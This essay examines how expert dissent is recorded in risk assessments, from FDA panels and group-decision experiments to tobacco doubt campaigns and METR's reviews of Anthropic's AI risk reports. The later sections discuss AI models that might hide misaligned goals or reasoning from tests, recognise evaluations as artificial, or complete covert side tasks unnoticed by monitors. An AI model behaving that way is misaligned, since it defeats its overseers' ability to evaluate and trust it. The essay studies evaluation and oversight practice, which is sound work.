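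Researchers disagree about why unanimity fell. In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord estimated that about half of panel members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that about 9 percent of votes cast in turn resulted from such herding. The analysis of 563 meetings instead attributes about half of the fall to broader discussion. Members who can't see how others vote before casting their own votes have more reason to question them beforehand, and the share of questions addressed to a fellow member by name rose from 8.0 to 9.9 percent. Quieter members also spoke more. The measure of breadth is crude, because it depends on how far apart a computer model places the meanings of the words in a transcript. The two explanations are compatible, since the same rule could discourage copying and encourage questions.

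The panels showed more disagreement even though members' names stayed attached to their votes. FDA guidance rejects secret ballots because each member's opinion should be "clearly understood and identified with that expert". The panels' result seems to conflict with the Federal Reserve results, in which newcomers became more cautious once the public could see what each of them had said. One likely reason for the difference is that panel members are outside experts, many of them temporary, whose careers don't depend on the chair. An organisation that asks its own employees to sign their dissents is more like the Federal Reserve.

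Both studies support collecting experts' answers before they can see anyone else's, but neither tested whether experts should write their answers down before the discussion begins, as the IPCC's guidance for authors suggests. The FDA's simultaneous vote usually follows a full day of discussion. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined split votes on the FDA's panel for heart devices and found that members who were due to speak later were more likely to be in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. Hiding the votes therefore doesn't remove every effect of the earlier discussion.

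A sensible procedure would use two rounds. Each expert would write down odds and reasons before anyone speaks, especially the most senior person. After the discussion, each would answer again without seeing the others' answers. Together, the two rounds would show how far apart the experts were at first and where they still disagreed after hearing one another's arguments. The people running the assessment could publish the first-round answers without names, so that nobody would have to explain a change of mind in public.

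### Groups that start out divided

*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) tested whether initial disagreement helps a group find the right answer. Three-person groups of German students had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. One candidate was clearly the best, with seven good attributes and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only six attributes per candidate, three good and three bad for the best one, and four good and two bad for each rival. Most students therefore began by preferring the wrong person, and a group could discover its mistake only by combining what its members knew.

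The researchers recorded each student's first choice privately and used these choices to form the groups. Results were available for 135 groups:

| First choices within the group | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
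| All three had received the full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when nobody started with the right answer, and a single dissenter helped as much as a three-way split. Divided groups talked for an average of 26 minutes and mentioned 71 percent of the available information, while united groups talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54 percent.

These groups had to reach a unanimous decision. In 42 groups, a member initially preferred the best candidate, but 16 of these groups still chose the wrong one, and their final answers did not include that member's view. Some of these students had presumably changed their minds, but others may have given way without being persuaded. A right to record dissent would have let any who were not persuaded show the correct answer to whoever made the appointment.

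This result is less secure than it looks. In the original 1985 experiment of this type, divided groups did no better than united ones (12 percent of divided groups chose correctly, against 24 percent of united groups), although Schulz-Hardt and colleagues argue that its method of creating disagreement had not worked well. The students in the 2006 experiment also knew that there was a correct answer and that their colleagues held some of the missing facts. Experts who disagree because they have seen different evidence are in a similar position, but more discussion may not bring experts closer to agreement when they have read the same papers and hold different models of how a harm would happen.

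Even a good discussion can produce a list of views that nobody has related to one another. In *Group-level integrative complexity*, Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues ran an experiment with 48 groups of four students. Disagreement led the groups to distinguish more perspectives, but it was going back over the discussion step by step that helped them combine these. This suggests that a written assessment should explain how the main text and the dissent bear on each other, as NASA's joint document does, rather than simply print one after the other.

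### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

An organisation with no natural dissenters can appoint one, but the psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that this would have the same effect. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes two experiments in which she tested this. In the first, people discussed compensation for an injury by computer in groups of four, and the researchers scripted every message that participants read from the others. Some participants read arguments from a dissenter who seemed to believe in a high award. Others read the same arguments from someone whom the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate. Participants who faced the sincere dissenter thought about both sides more evenly, while those who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for their own position.

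*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds with an accomplice of the researchers, who typed the same comments in every condition. Groups with a devil's advocate either didn't know the advocate's own view, knew that the advocate disagreed with the assigned argument, or knew that the advocate agreed with it. Participants who faced the sincere dissenter proposed more and better solutions afterwards. None of the three advocates had a significant effect, even the one known to agree with the assigned argument. Nemeth's explanation is that people respond differently to someone playing a part, because they can't hope to change that person's mind.

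These experiments measured thoughts and proposals, and a group with more ideas doesn't necessarily choose a better one. But Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews in which devil's advocates improved group decisions, perhaps because they structured the discussion. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) examines how three-person groups came to put more money into a losing option. This tendency was weaker in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. Devil's advocates may therefore work best by drawing out disagreement that already exists.

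This implies that in a written assessment, a section on "alternative views" by an assigned author can't replace a dissent that someone believes. Both may contain the same arguments, but only a sincere dissent shows the reader that an expert who has seen the evidence rejects the judgment. An assessment should make clear which kind it contains. The experiments can't show how much of the benefit remains in writing, because their participants exchanged messages with the dissenter during the discussion, while a policymaker who reads a footnote weeks later can't question its author.

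### How readers react to conflicting experts

Suppose one expert puts the chance that a treatment will work at 25 percent and another puts it at 75. This leaves a reader about as uncertain as if both had said that the chance was somewhere between 25 and 75 percent. However, *Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) found in three studies that people generally preferred experts who were vague but agreed, and thought conflicting experts less credible. One explanation Smithson offers is that conflict makes people suspect that one of the experts is untrustworthy. Another is that conflict forces people to disagree with at least one expert, whereas they can agree with two vague experts and remain uncertain.

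This gives assessment writers a reason to prefer the kind of vague wording that the intelligence chiefs adopted in 1951. But people's preference was strong only when the possible outcome was good. When the outcome was bad, as it is in a risk assessment, they divided almost evenly, and when a bad outcome was likely they tended to prefer conflicting experts, perhaps because one of them offered some hope. The loss of credibility did not depend on the outcome in this way.

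Later research suggests that the preference also depends on what readers are comparing. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, people chose between a small certain payment and a gamble with a larger prize. They were just as willing to gamble when two sources gave conflicting odds as when the odds were a vague range. But when they had to choose between a gamble with conflicting odds and an equivalent one with vague odds, they overwhelmingly chose the vague one. *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions* (Dan, Sanghvi and Levy, 2023), which seems to describe the same research, used a certain payment of $5 and prizes of up to $120.

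Most readers of a risk assessment see only one, so they may treat a recorded split among experts much as they would a wide range. But when an official compares two assessments of similar risks, an organisation that admits to a split could look less reliable than one that covers the same split with a vague phrase, even though the first gives the official more information. A common rule requiring every organisation to report its disagreements would remove that disadvantage.

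Confident people may also receive too much attention. Baillon et al. (2012) found that when sources conflict, people give extra weight to those who express certainty. A dissenter who writes that a harm "will not happen" could therefore sway readers more than a main text that gives it a 10 percent chance, regardless of the evidence. Asking both sides for probabilities and for the evidence that would change their minds makes unsupported certainty easier to notice.

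These experiments mostly used small gambles or hypothetical choices. Research on science communication comes closer to testing whether readers will trust an assessment and act on it. A 2020 review by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that reports of disagreement among scientists tended to have negative effects on audiences, while numerical uncertainty, such as an error range, tended to have positive effects or none. Recording dissent can therefore reduce readers' trust. This is a reason to record it as two stated probabilities with the reasons for each, since a bare statement that "experts disagree" gives readers no numbers. Researchers could test directly whether that format avoids the loss of trust, using real assessments and the officials who read them.

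### Does recorded dissent help those who want delay?

People who oppose a costly safeguard can point to any dissent and say that the experts should settle their differences first. The loss of credibility that Smithson found would help them. But in other experiments, people tended to make more pessimistic forecasts when experts conflicted than when the experts agreed on a range, possibly because adopting the worse estimate seemed prudent. So a visible split doesn't always make readers complacent. Still, a determined industry can use the appearance of disagreement to great effect, as the tobacco industry did.

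After new research linked smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies published an advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers on 4 January 1954. They said that, according to "distinguished authorities", there was no agreement about the cause of the disease and no proof that cigarettes were one of the causes. They also said that "numerous scientists" questioned the statistics. They promised to pay for more research, and they disputed the link for decades. In 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, wrote in an internal memo that "doubt is our product". A US federal court ruled in 2006 that the companies had conspired to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking.

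The advertisement did not name or count the authorities, or say how many scientists held the opposite view. It gave no estimate of the risk for smokers to compare with the published ones. It also left out a disagreement inside the industry. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, had surveyed the research for the company and reported that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. A duty to record dissent would have worked against this campaign by requiring the companies to publish Teague's view beside their own.

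Some scientists did put their names to their doubts that smoking causes lung cancer. From 1957, the British statistician Ronald Fisher argued that an inherited trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer, so smoking itself could be harmless. Readers needed to know that Fisher was also a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers. But because he gave a reason, other scientists could work out what would have to be true if he was right.

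The American statistician Jerome Cornfield and several colleagues did this in 1959. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that an inherited trait multiplies a person's risk of lung cancer by k. If a share s of smokers and a smaller share n of non-smokers have the trait, the ratio of the smokers' cancer rate to the non-smokers' is:

ratio = [1 + s(k − 1)] / [1 + n(k − 1)]

However large k is, this ratio is smaller than s/n. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers, so to explain the difference, the trait would have to be more than nine times as common among smokers. If a tenth of non-smokers had it, more than 90 percent of smokers would need to have it. Nobody knew of any such trait, and it would have to be even more common among heavy smokers, whose cancer rates were higher still.

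Fisher's dissent was mistaken, but his opponents could test it, and the results strengthened the case against smoking. Nobody could test the tobacco companies' claim that "numerous scientists" had doubts in this way, because it did not depend on any particular fact, so the companies could repeat it every year whatever new studies found. Readers can therefore judge a dissent partly by whether its author has said what would show it to be wrong.

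Numbers also make dissent harder to misrepresent. If a report states that 2 of 40 experts reject a judgment, a campaigner can't easily present the two as half the field. Odds show how far the dissenters differ from the main text. Someone who wants to delay action can still quote the dissent without the numbers, and many people will never check. But if the record is public, a journalist or an opponent can correct the quotation within minutes.

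A recorded dissent is sometimes a good reason to delay buying a safeguard, because the disagreement shows that research is worth paying for first. When the experts all want the safeguard despite their disagreement, the record should include that agreement beside the dissent. Otherwise, readers may assume that experts who disagree about the size of a risk also disagree about whether to act.

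## How AI developers' risk reports treat disagreement now

R. J. Reynolds could keep Teague's findings out of the tobacco companies' advertisement because it controlled both the evidence and the text. AI developers have similar control over their risk reports, though some now let outsiders check them. The fullest public record of disagreement concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025 and published its criticisms.

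### Where disagreement can enter

The employees who test a model may interpret the results differently from the people who write the report. An internal review team may reject part of its argument, senior managers may overrule their advisers, and a board may ask for another opinion.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, its policy on severe risks, assigns an internal Safety Advisory Group to recommend safeguards. The company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. A 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has internal councils review the company's plans for models that approach dangerous levels of capability. In both companies, advisers and decision-makers can therefore disagree before anything is published. If a company publishes only the decision, readers can't tell whether the advisers supported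 it, were split or advised against it.

Some material in Anthropic's reports could be mistaken for recorded dissent. The contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows a limitations section with a heading that models might have stronger covert capabilities "than we believe". As with the Board of National Estimates practice that Keith Clark described, readers learn that the authors have considered being wrong, but not whether any colleague thinks they are.

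The same report has a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Anthropic trained Claude, and the assessment concerns other Claude models. If Claude agrees with the assessment, readers can't easily tell how much of its agreement comes from the evidence and how much from its training. Specific criticism would be more useful, because readers could check it whatever its source.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its board. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the August report, says the trust may request an external review of that report but had not done so. This power matters because people who write a risk report have an obvious reason to avoid a hostile reviewer. METR reviewed two parts of the August report anyway.

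### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic published its first report of this kind in October 2025, as practice for obligations it might take on later. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released two reviews with the report, one by METR and one by its own employees Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger.

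Publishing a signed internal review goes further than the NRC's procedures require. But Ziegler and Hubinger were reviewing their own employer's work. Criticism in such a review deserves more weight than praise, because employees have more to lose by criticising.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) separately graded each main claim on whether Anthropic gave enough information, whether its reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. METR could therefore accept a claim while rejecting the argument for it. It also sorted its objections by severity. A "minor" issue was very unlikely to change the risk report's conclusion, a "significant" one cast meaningful doubt on a claim without changing the conclusion, and a "critical" one was likely to affect the conclusion.

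METR agreed that the risk was low, but only "mostly" agreed with two of Anthropic's three supporting claims. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought this left open whether the model could conceal simple reasoning, such as recognising that it was being tested. If it could, Anthropic's behavioural tests would be less reassuring than the company suggested. METR still considered serious sabotage unlikely, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

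The review also led Anthropic to revise a factual claim. METR had asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions about how it trained the model, including that training had not put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which researchers read for signs of bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. No dissent was needed on this point because an outside reviewer's questions led Anthropic to recheck an answer it had not considered carefully enough.

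METR had less success in finding out what other employees thought. It asked Anthropic to let staff read the company's answers, and to let METR interview people who had not yet seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers, and METR was free to contact other employees privately. But METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published its review, and that person's account was broadly consistent with the company's. When METR asked about whistleblowing, Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the risk report, and that it had received no reports of sabotage-related failures to follow its safety policy. As at the NRC, a lack of complaints doesn't show that staff agreed.

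### Sixteen employees and one question

By February 2026, Anthropic's newest model, Opus 4.6, did so well on most of the company's tests of autonomous work that Anthropic could no longer use them to find the model's limits. To judge whether it could automate AI research, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and supporting software. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could.

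Five of them had first answered differently. According to the model's system card, a technical document that Anthropic publishes with each model, three had thought it likely and two had thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) adds that one of the five never directly answered the question in the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been "answering something different", and counted them among those who did not think the model met the threshold.

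| | Less than 50% likely within three months | Likely within three months | Already possible | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After the follow-up | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| As Anthropic counted them | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking people what they meant is reasonable, because if the five had answered a different question, leaving their answers alone would have recorded a disagreement that didn't exist. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and a follow-up of this kind can only lower the estimate of risk. Some of the other eleven may also have misread the question, or might have changed their minds if asked to reconsider.

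It may also put pressure on people. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) called the size of this effect very uncertain. By May, METR had read Anthropic's summaries of the follow-up conversations, but not the conversations themselves, and saw no reason to think the pressure had been strong.

METR thought two features of the survey's wording could also nudge employees towards lower answers. The survey opened with a statement that their answers were one of the main inputs to a decision about whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The key question then appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

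A larger problem was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so someone who put the chance at 1 percent had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45. If "likely" meant at least 50 percent and "already possible" meant 100, the 16 first answers averaged at least 22 percent, even if the other eleven people all meant zero. The answers after the follow-up could average anywhere from zero to almost 50 percent. Someone who would pay for a safeguard if the chance were 10 percent could not tell from them whether to buy it. The 22 percent would be misleading if the five had misread the question, but a second survey with clearer wording and numerical answers could have settled whether they had.

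METR recommended such answers, along with a larger sample and neutral wording. It also doubted that employees can judge these questions well, because its own randomised trials had shown that people struggle to estimate AI's effect on their work. Anthropic could improve the procedure further by putting the clarified question to all 16 people at once and publishing both sets of answers. It deserves credit for disclosing the first set in the system card, since readers would otherwise have seen a unanimous panel.

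### Agreement with the conclusion but not the argument

METR has accepted the main conclusion about risk in each of its five reviews:

| METR's review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's view of the conclusion | METR's main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed | Anthropic overstated what its tests of the model's behaviour could rule out |
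| March 2026 | Very low but not negligible sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 | Agreed | Weak evidence about the model's goals and the limits of its abilities |
| May 2026 | Very low risk from automated research by Opus 4.6 | Agreed | Anthropic's evidence did not establish this |
| October 2026 | Low risk from misaligned models in July | Agreed, as a best guess | The risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited |
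| November 2026 | Low risk from automated research by the July models | Agreed | The models may have crossed an early-warning threshold |

Someone who read only the third column would count five endorsements and miss the reservations, which show that METR's agreement depended on evidence that might not be available for the next model.

The March review has a long section headed "Issues and points of disagreement". Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals (goals its developers did not intend) from the company's tests. METR marked its position on this claim as "uncertain". It expected the model to recognise many of the tests as artificial, and it knew of several small misbehaviours that the tests had missed. It also wrote that it would have been less confident in the overall conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks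 without a major incident, which was evidence that nobody had when Anthropic decided to release the model.

In May, METR (2026) wrote in its summary of the review of the section on automated research that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do the work, and because there were no public reports of the model automating an important field of research.

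METR also disputed Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research. METR replied that progress could accelerate dangerously before then. If AI systems ran and analysed all the experiments, research could become much faster even if people still chose its direction. Anthropic had also assumed that AI would automate AI research earlier than other dangerous research, such as work on biological weapons. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it. These objections matter more than the flaws in the survey, because even a perfect survey on full automation would not have measured the earlier danger.

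METR's clearest example of agreement for different reasons is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

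According to its report's contents list, Anthropic had more reasons than METR to think the risk was low, including that the models probably lacked strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment was unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. If the next model were far more capable, Anthropic would lose the first reason but could still cite the others, while METR would lose its main one. The two organisations agreed about the July models, but they could therefore disagree sharply about the models' successors, even if both read the new evidence correctly.

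The dispute in November was partly about whether a rule applied. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A finding of low risk doesn't answer whether they had crossed it, and doesn't answer Michael Peck's objection about the Diablo Canyon licence either.

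### Why METR published two versions

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report in March and May 2026 because Anthropic revised the report in response to METR's criticism. Anthropic shared the original report with METR on 11 February and received a draft review two weeks later. On 3 March it sent METR a revised report, which METR also reviewed.

The updated version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drops two significant issues and six minor ones. The first significant issue was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as the main way that dangerous goals could arise, while METR thought that other stages of training could also produce them. The second was that Anthropic needed to specify more clearly which capabilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally in claims that a test could refute. After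 the revision, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on one of Anthropic's four key claims, that models trained by the company's current methods were relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals.

Someone who read only the updated review could still find the dropped issues in an appendix, which also mentions that METR had updated its summary tables. But they wouldn't see the earlier grade or a change in METR's wording. METR originally wrote that Opus 4.6 differed enough from its predecessor that the older model's good behaviour could not provide strong reassurance, then changed this to say the differences were only "plausibly" large enough.

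METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original, because it covers the report as METR first received it. The original also shows how strong Anthropic's argument was before an outsider helped improve it, so it is a better guide to the quality of risk reports that no outsider reviews.

Another limitation of the updated review published in May is that METR based it on changes it expected Anthropic to make. In the original review, METR raised as a significant issue that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. In the update, METR raised no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence, because it assumed the company would correct the count. A footnote and an appendix explain this, but the summary table rates the information as sufficient.

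Publishing both versions protects the reviewer from the late changes to disputed text that Carlin complained about. METR also quotes many of the sentences it disputes, so its objections still make sense after Anthropic replaces those sentences. This is an improvement on the 2025 pilot, when METR disclosed that an earlier draft of its review had listed 23 issues and the final one 12, some of them new. At least eleven of the original issues were missing from the final version, and readers could not tell what they were.

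METR dropped some objections for reasons it couldn't fully explain, and in 2026 marked them as "resolved by private correspondence". In one case, METR wanted to know why Opus 4.6 refused less often than earlier models to help with AI safety research. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic gave it information about the cause, but readers can't judge whether that answer was adequate.

A developer's private answers don't always reassure a reviewer. Anthropic reported results from a test of whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It later told METR that the test had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

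### OpenAI's replies on its open-weight models

OpenAI used a different format in August 2025, when it released its gpt-oss open-weight models. It had retrained the models for harmful uses to estimate what a malicious user could achieve, and asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. According to the models' system card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. It also listed the three highly urgent ones it declined.

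Unlike METR's reviews, this record includes the developer's own account of what it did with outside advice. It also shows that OpenAI complied selectively, acting on three-quarters of the urgent recommendations but only two of the other ten. These priorities are sensible if the reviewers ranked their recommendations well, but readers of the card can't assess the eight less urgent recommendations that OpenAI did not act on.

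A list of recommendations, or a count of those adopted, also doesn't show whether reviewers disagreed with the conclusion. A reviewer who asks for another experiment may think the conclusion is wrong, or may accept it and want stronger support for it. If each reviewer had also graded OpenAI's main conclusion, as METR does with Anthropic's, readers would know whether the declined recommendations could have changed the result.

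METR has since piloted an arrangement in which it, as the outside body, is responsible for the main text of the assessment, so a company that rejected one of its judgments would be the dissenter. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which studied the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Readers can compare the companies on one set of questions, but METR still depends on each company for the evidence.

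### What readers can't see

Companies have good reasons to remove material from a risk report if it might help people misuse a model or help competitors. Redactions leave readers less informed, but an outside reviewer can reduce that problem by telling them how much the missing material matters. For the February 2026 sabotage report, METR checked five redactions, four made to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. It judged that revealing them would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, and that they had little influence on its own conclusions. Given that judgment, readers can treat METR's published objections as nearly complete.

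In November, it became much harder for outside experts to interpret the evidence for themselves. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't see it.

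Redaction can also remove the authors' own doubts. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

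The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it would have made readers think the authors were more certain than they were. Redaction also made the public version more reassuring in the October review, where the examples Anthropic withheld led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. These cases show why a reviewer should report whether redacted evidence made it more or less worried, even when it can't describe that evidence. Two cases are too few to show that redaction usually makes a report more reassuring, and METR had found the earlier redactions mostly harmless.

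Until October 2026, Anthropic could also veto METR's reviews. There is no sign that it used this power to suppress a conclusion. METR reworded one minor issue in the March review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained its models, and made no redactions in May. Jurkovic and colleagues also reported no redactions in October, and no change to their conclusions. A veto can still influence a reviewer who expects the company to use it. In the spring, METR reduced this risk by getting permission to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if it never appeared. In describing the terms for its November reviews, METR mentions a right to redact non-public information, but no veto.

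Anthropic also chooses its reviewers. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It required evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. This removes one obvious conflict of interest, but a developer still decides whose disagreement the public will see when it chooses its reviewers.

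A month earlier, SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued that METR was too close to Anthropic, too small, and had no authority that the company could not revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR did write that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, which counts against the strongest version of this criticism. But social ties could more subtly affect how severely a reviewer grades a problem. METR used no "critical" grade in its March or May reviews. In May it wrote that without outside evidence, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would probably have graded some issues as critical if the answers had been unsatisfactory. A reviewer chosen by the trust or a regulator could make the same judgment, and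 readers would have less reason to wonder whether social ties had influenced it.

An external review can also leave out the details of a disagreement. Brinsa reports that "most METR staff" who worked on the November assessment judged that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Readers can tell from "most" that METR's team was not unanimous, but not how many people disagreed or whether they thought progress was faster or slower.

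## What a dissent record would add to AI threat documentation, and what it would risk

METR's November assessment would have been much more informative if it had given the number of staff who disagreed, their estimate and their reason for it. A developer could put the same information beside any disputed judgment in its risk report. Everything in the following example is invented, including the company, reviewers and numbers.

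### An invented entry

A developer is about to release a new AI model. In one of the developer's threat models, a novice with no scientific training tries to make a biological weapon. The draft risk report states that the AI model gives a novice little help, meaning that a novice using it would be less than twice as likely to succeed as one using a search engine. Seven reviewers each write down the chance that this judgment is wrong, discuss the evidence, and then answer again. Their final answers are 3, 4, 5, 5, 8, 35 and 45 percent. Under the developer's rules, if the chance is above 10 percent, only vetted users may get advanced help with biology from the model.

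| Part | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Disputed judgment | The model does not double a novice's chance of completing the steps in the threat model |
| Rival position | There is a 35 to 45 percent chance that it does; the other reviewers say 3 to 8 percent |
| Holders | Two of seven reviewers, an employee and an outside contractor. Both have taught beginners in a laboratory, as has one of the other five. The internal file gives their names |
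| Reasons | The judgment rests on a one-day written test, in which novices with the model did little better than novices with a search engine. The dissenters think the model helps most over several weeks, when people's work goes wrong and they ask why |
| What would settle it | An eight-week trial in which 218 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task, half of them with the model and half with a search engine |
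| Effect on the decision | If the dissenters are right, the company should restrict advanced biology help to vetted users. All seven reviewers want to keep the existing filters on dangerous requests |
| Owner's reply | The head of risk assessment accepts that the test was too short, but keeps the judgment because novices gained nothing from the previous model in a longer trial. The company will pay for a new trial. If there is no result by the review date, the restriction will apply until there is one |
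| Line in the summary | Five of seven reviewers see a 3 to 8 percent chance that the model doubles a novice's chance of success. Two put it at 35 to 45 percent, because the company's test was too short to measure help over several weeks. A trial should report by 30 April 2027 |
| Review date | 30 April 2027, or earlier if the company upgrades the model or learns of a serious attempt at misuse |

The two dissenters read the owner's reply before the company published the entry, and they still disagreed. Without that information, readers couldn't tell whether the reply had persuaded them.

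### Testing the gains

Without the entry, the company's leaders would read that the model gives novices little help, and would release it to everyone. The entry shows them that this decision depends on one judgment, based on a test that everyone now agrees was too short. A pooled figure would not have been a reliable warning, because the median of the seven answers is 5 percent and the mean is 15 percent, and the decision to restrict the model would have depended on which one was used.

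Leaders benefit only if the list of dissents is short. A risk report can contain dozens of judgments, and a board that receives forty dissents will struggle to find the one that matters. A practical rule is to put a dissent in the summary only if the company would act differently if the dissenters were right. If the two dissenters had answered 9 percent, just below the company's limit, their dissent could have been left out of the summary and kept in the file.

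For evaluators, the entry identifies the experiment to run, and the odds show how large it has to be. Suppose that 20 percent of novices with a search engine complete the harmless task, and that the model either doubles this to 40 percent or makes no difference. With 82 people in each group, the trial would detect a real doubling 80 percent of the time and give a false alarm 2.5 percent of the time. Many researchers would accept those error rates. To see how a negative result should affect the dissenters, multiply their odds by how much more likely that result is if the model doubles the success rate than if it doesn't. Starting from 40 percent, the midpoint of the two answers:

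(40/60) × (20/97.5) = 0.137

These odds correspond to a probability of 12 percent, still above the company's limit, so the dissenters could accept the result and still reasonably want the restriction. With 109 people in each group, the trial would detect a doubling 90 percent of the time. A negative result would lower the dissenters' probability to about 6 percent, and a positive result would raise the majority's from 5 percent to about 65 percent. The larger trial could therefore move either side across the limit, and the evaluators would have had no reason to recruit the extra 54 people without the dissenters' odds.

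Both sides have to agree before the test that the harmless task is a fair substitute for the real one, or the losing side will probably argue afterwards that it wasn't. Some disputes can't be tested this way. If reviewers disagree about whether a much more capable future model would hide its goals, they may only be able to list in the entry evidence that would shift each side's view a little.

The entry also lets later readers score both sides, but a single result may not tell them much. The majority gave a 95 percent chance that the model does not double the success rate, and the dissenters gave 60 percent. If the model does not double it, the majority's forecast looks better, but only by about 1.6 to 1. If it does, the dissenters' forecast looks better by 8 to 1. A series of disputes would tell readers more. Over twenty like this one, the majority would expect to be wrong about once, and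 the dissenters would expect the majority to be wrong about eight times. Readers will never be able to score some disputes, because the company will adopt the safeguard the dissenters wanted and nobody will learn whether it was necessary.

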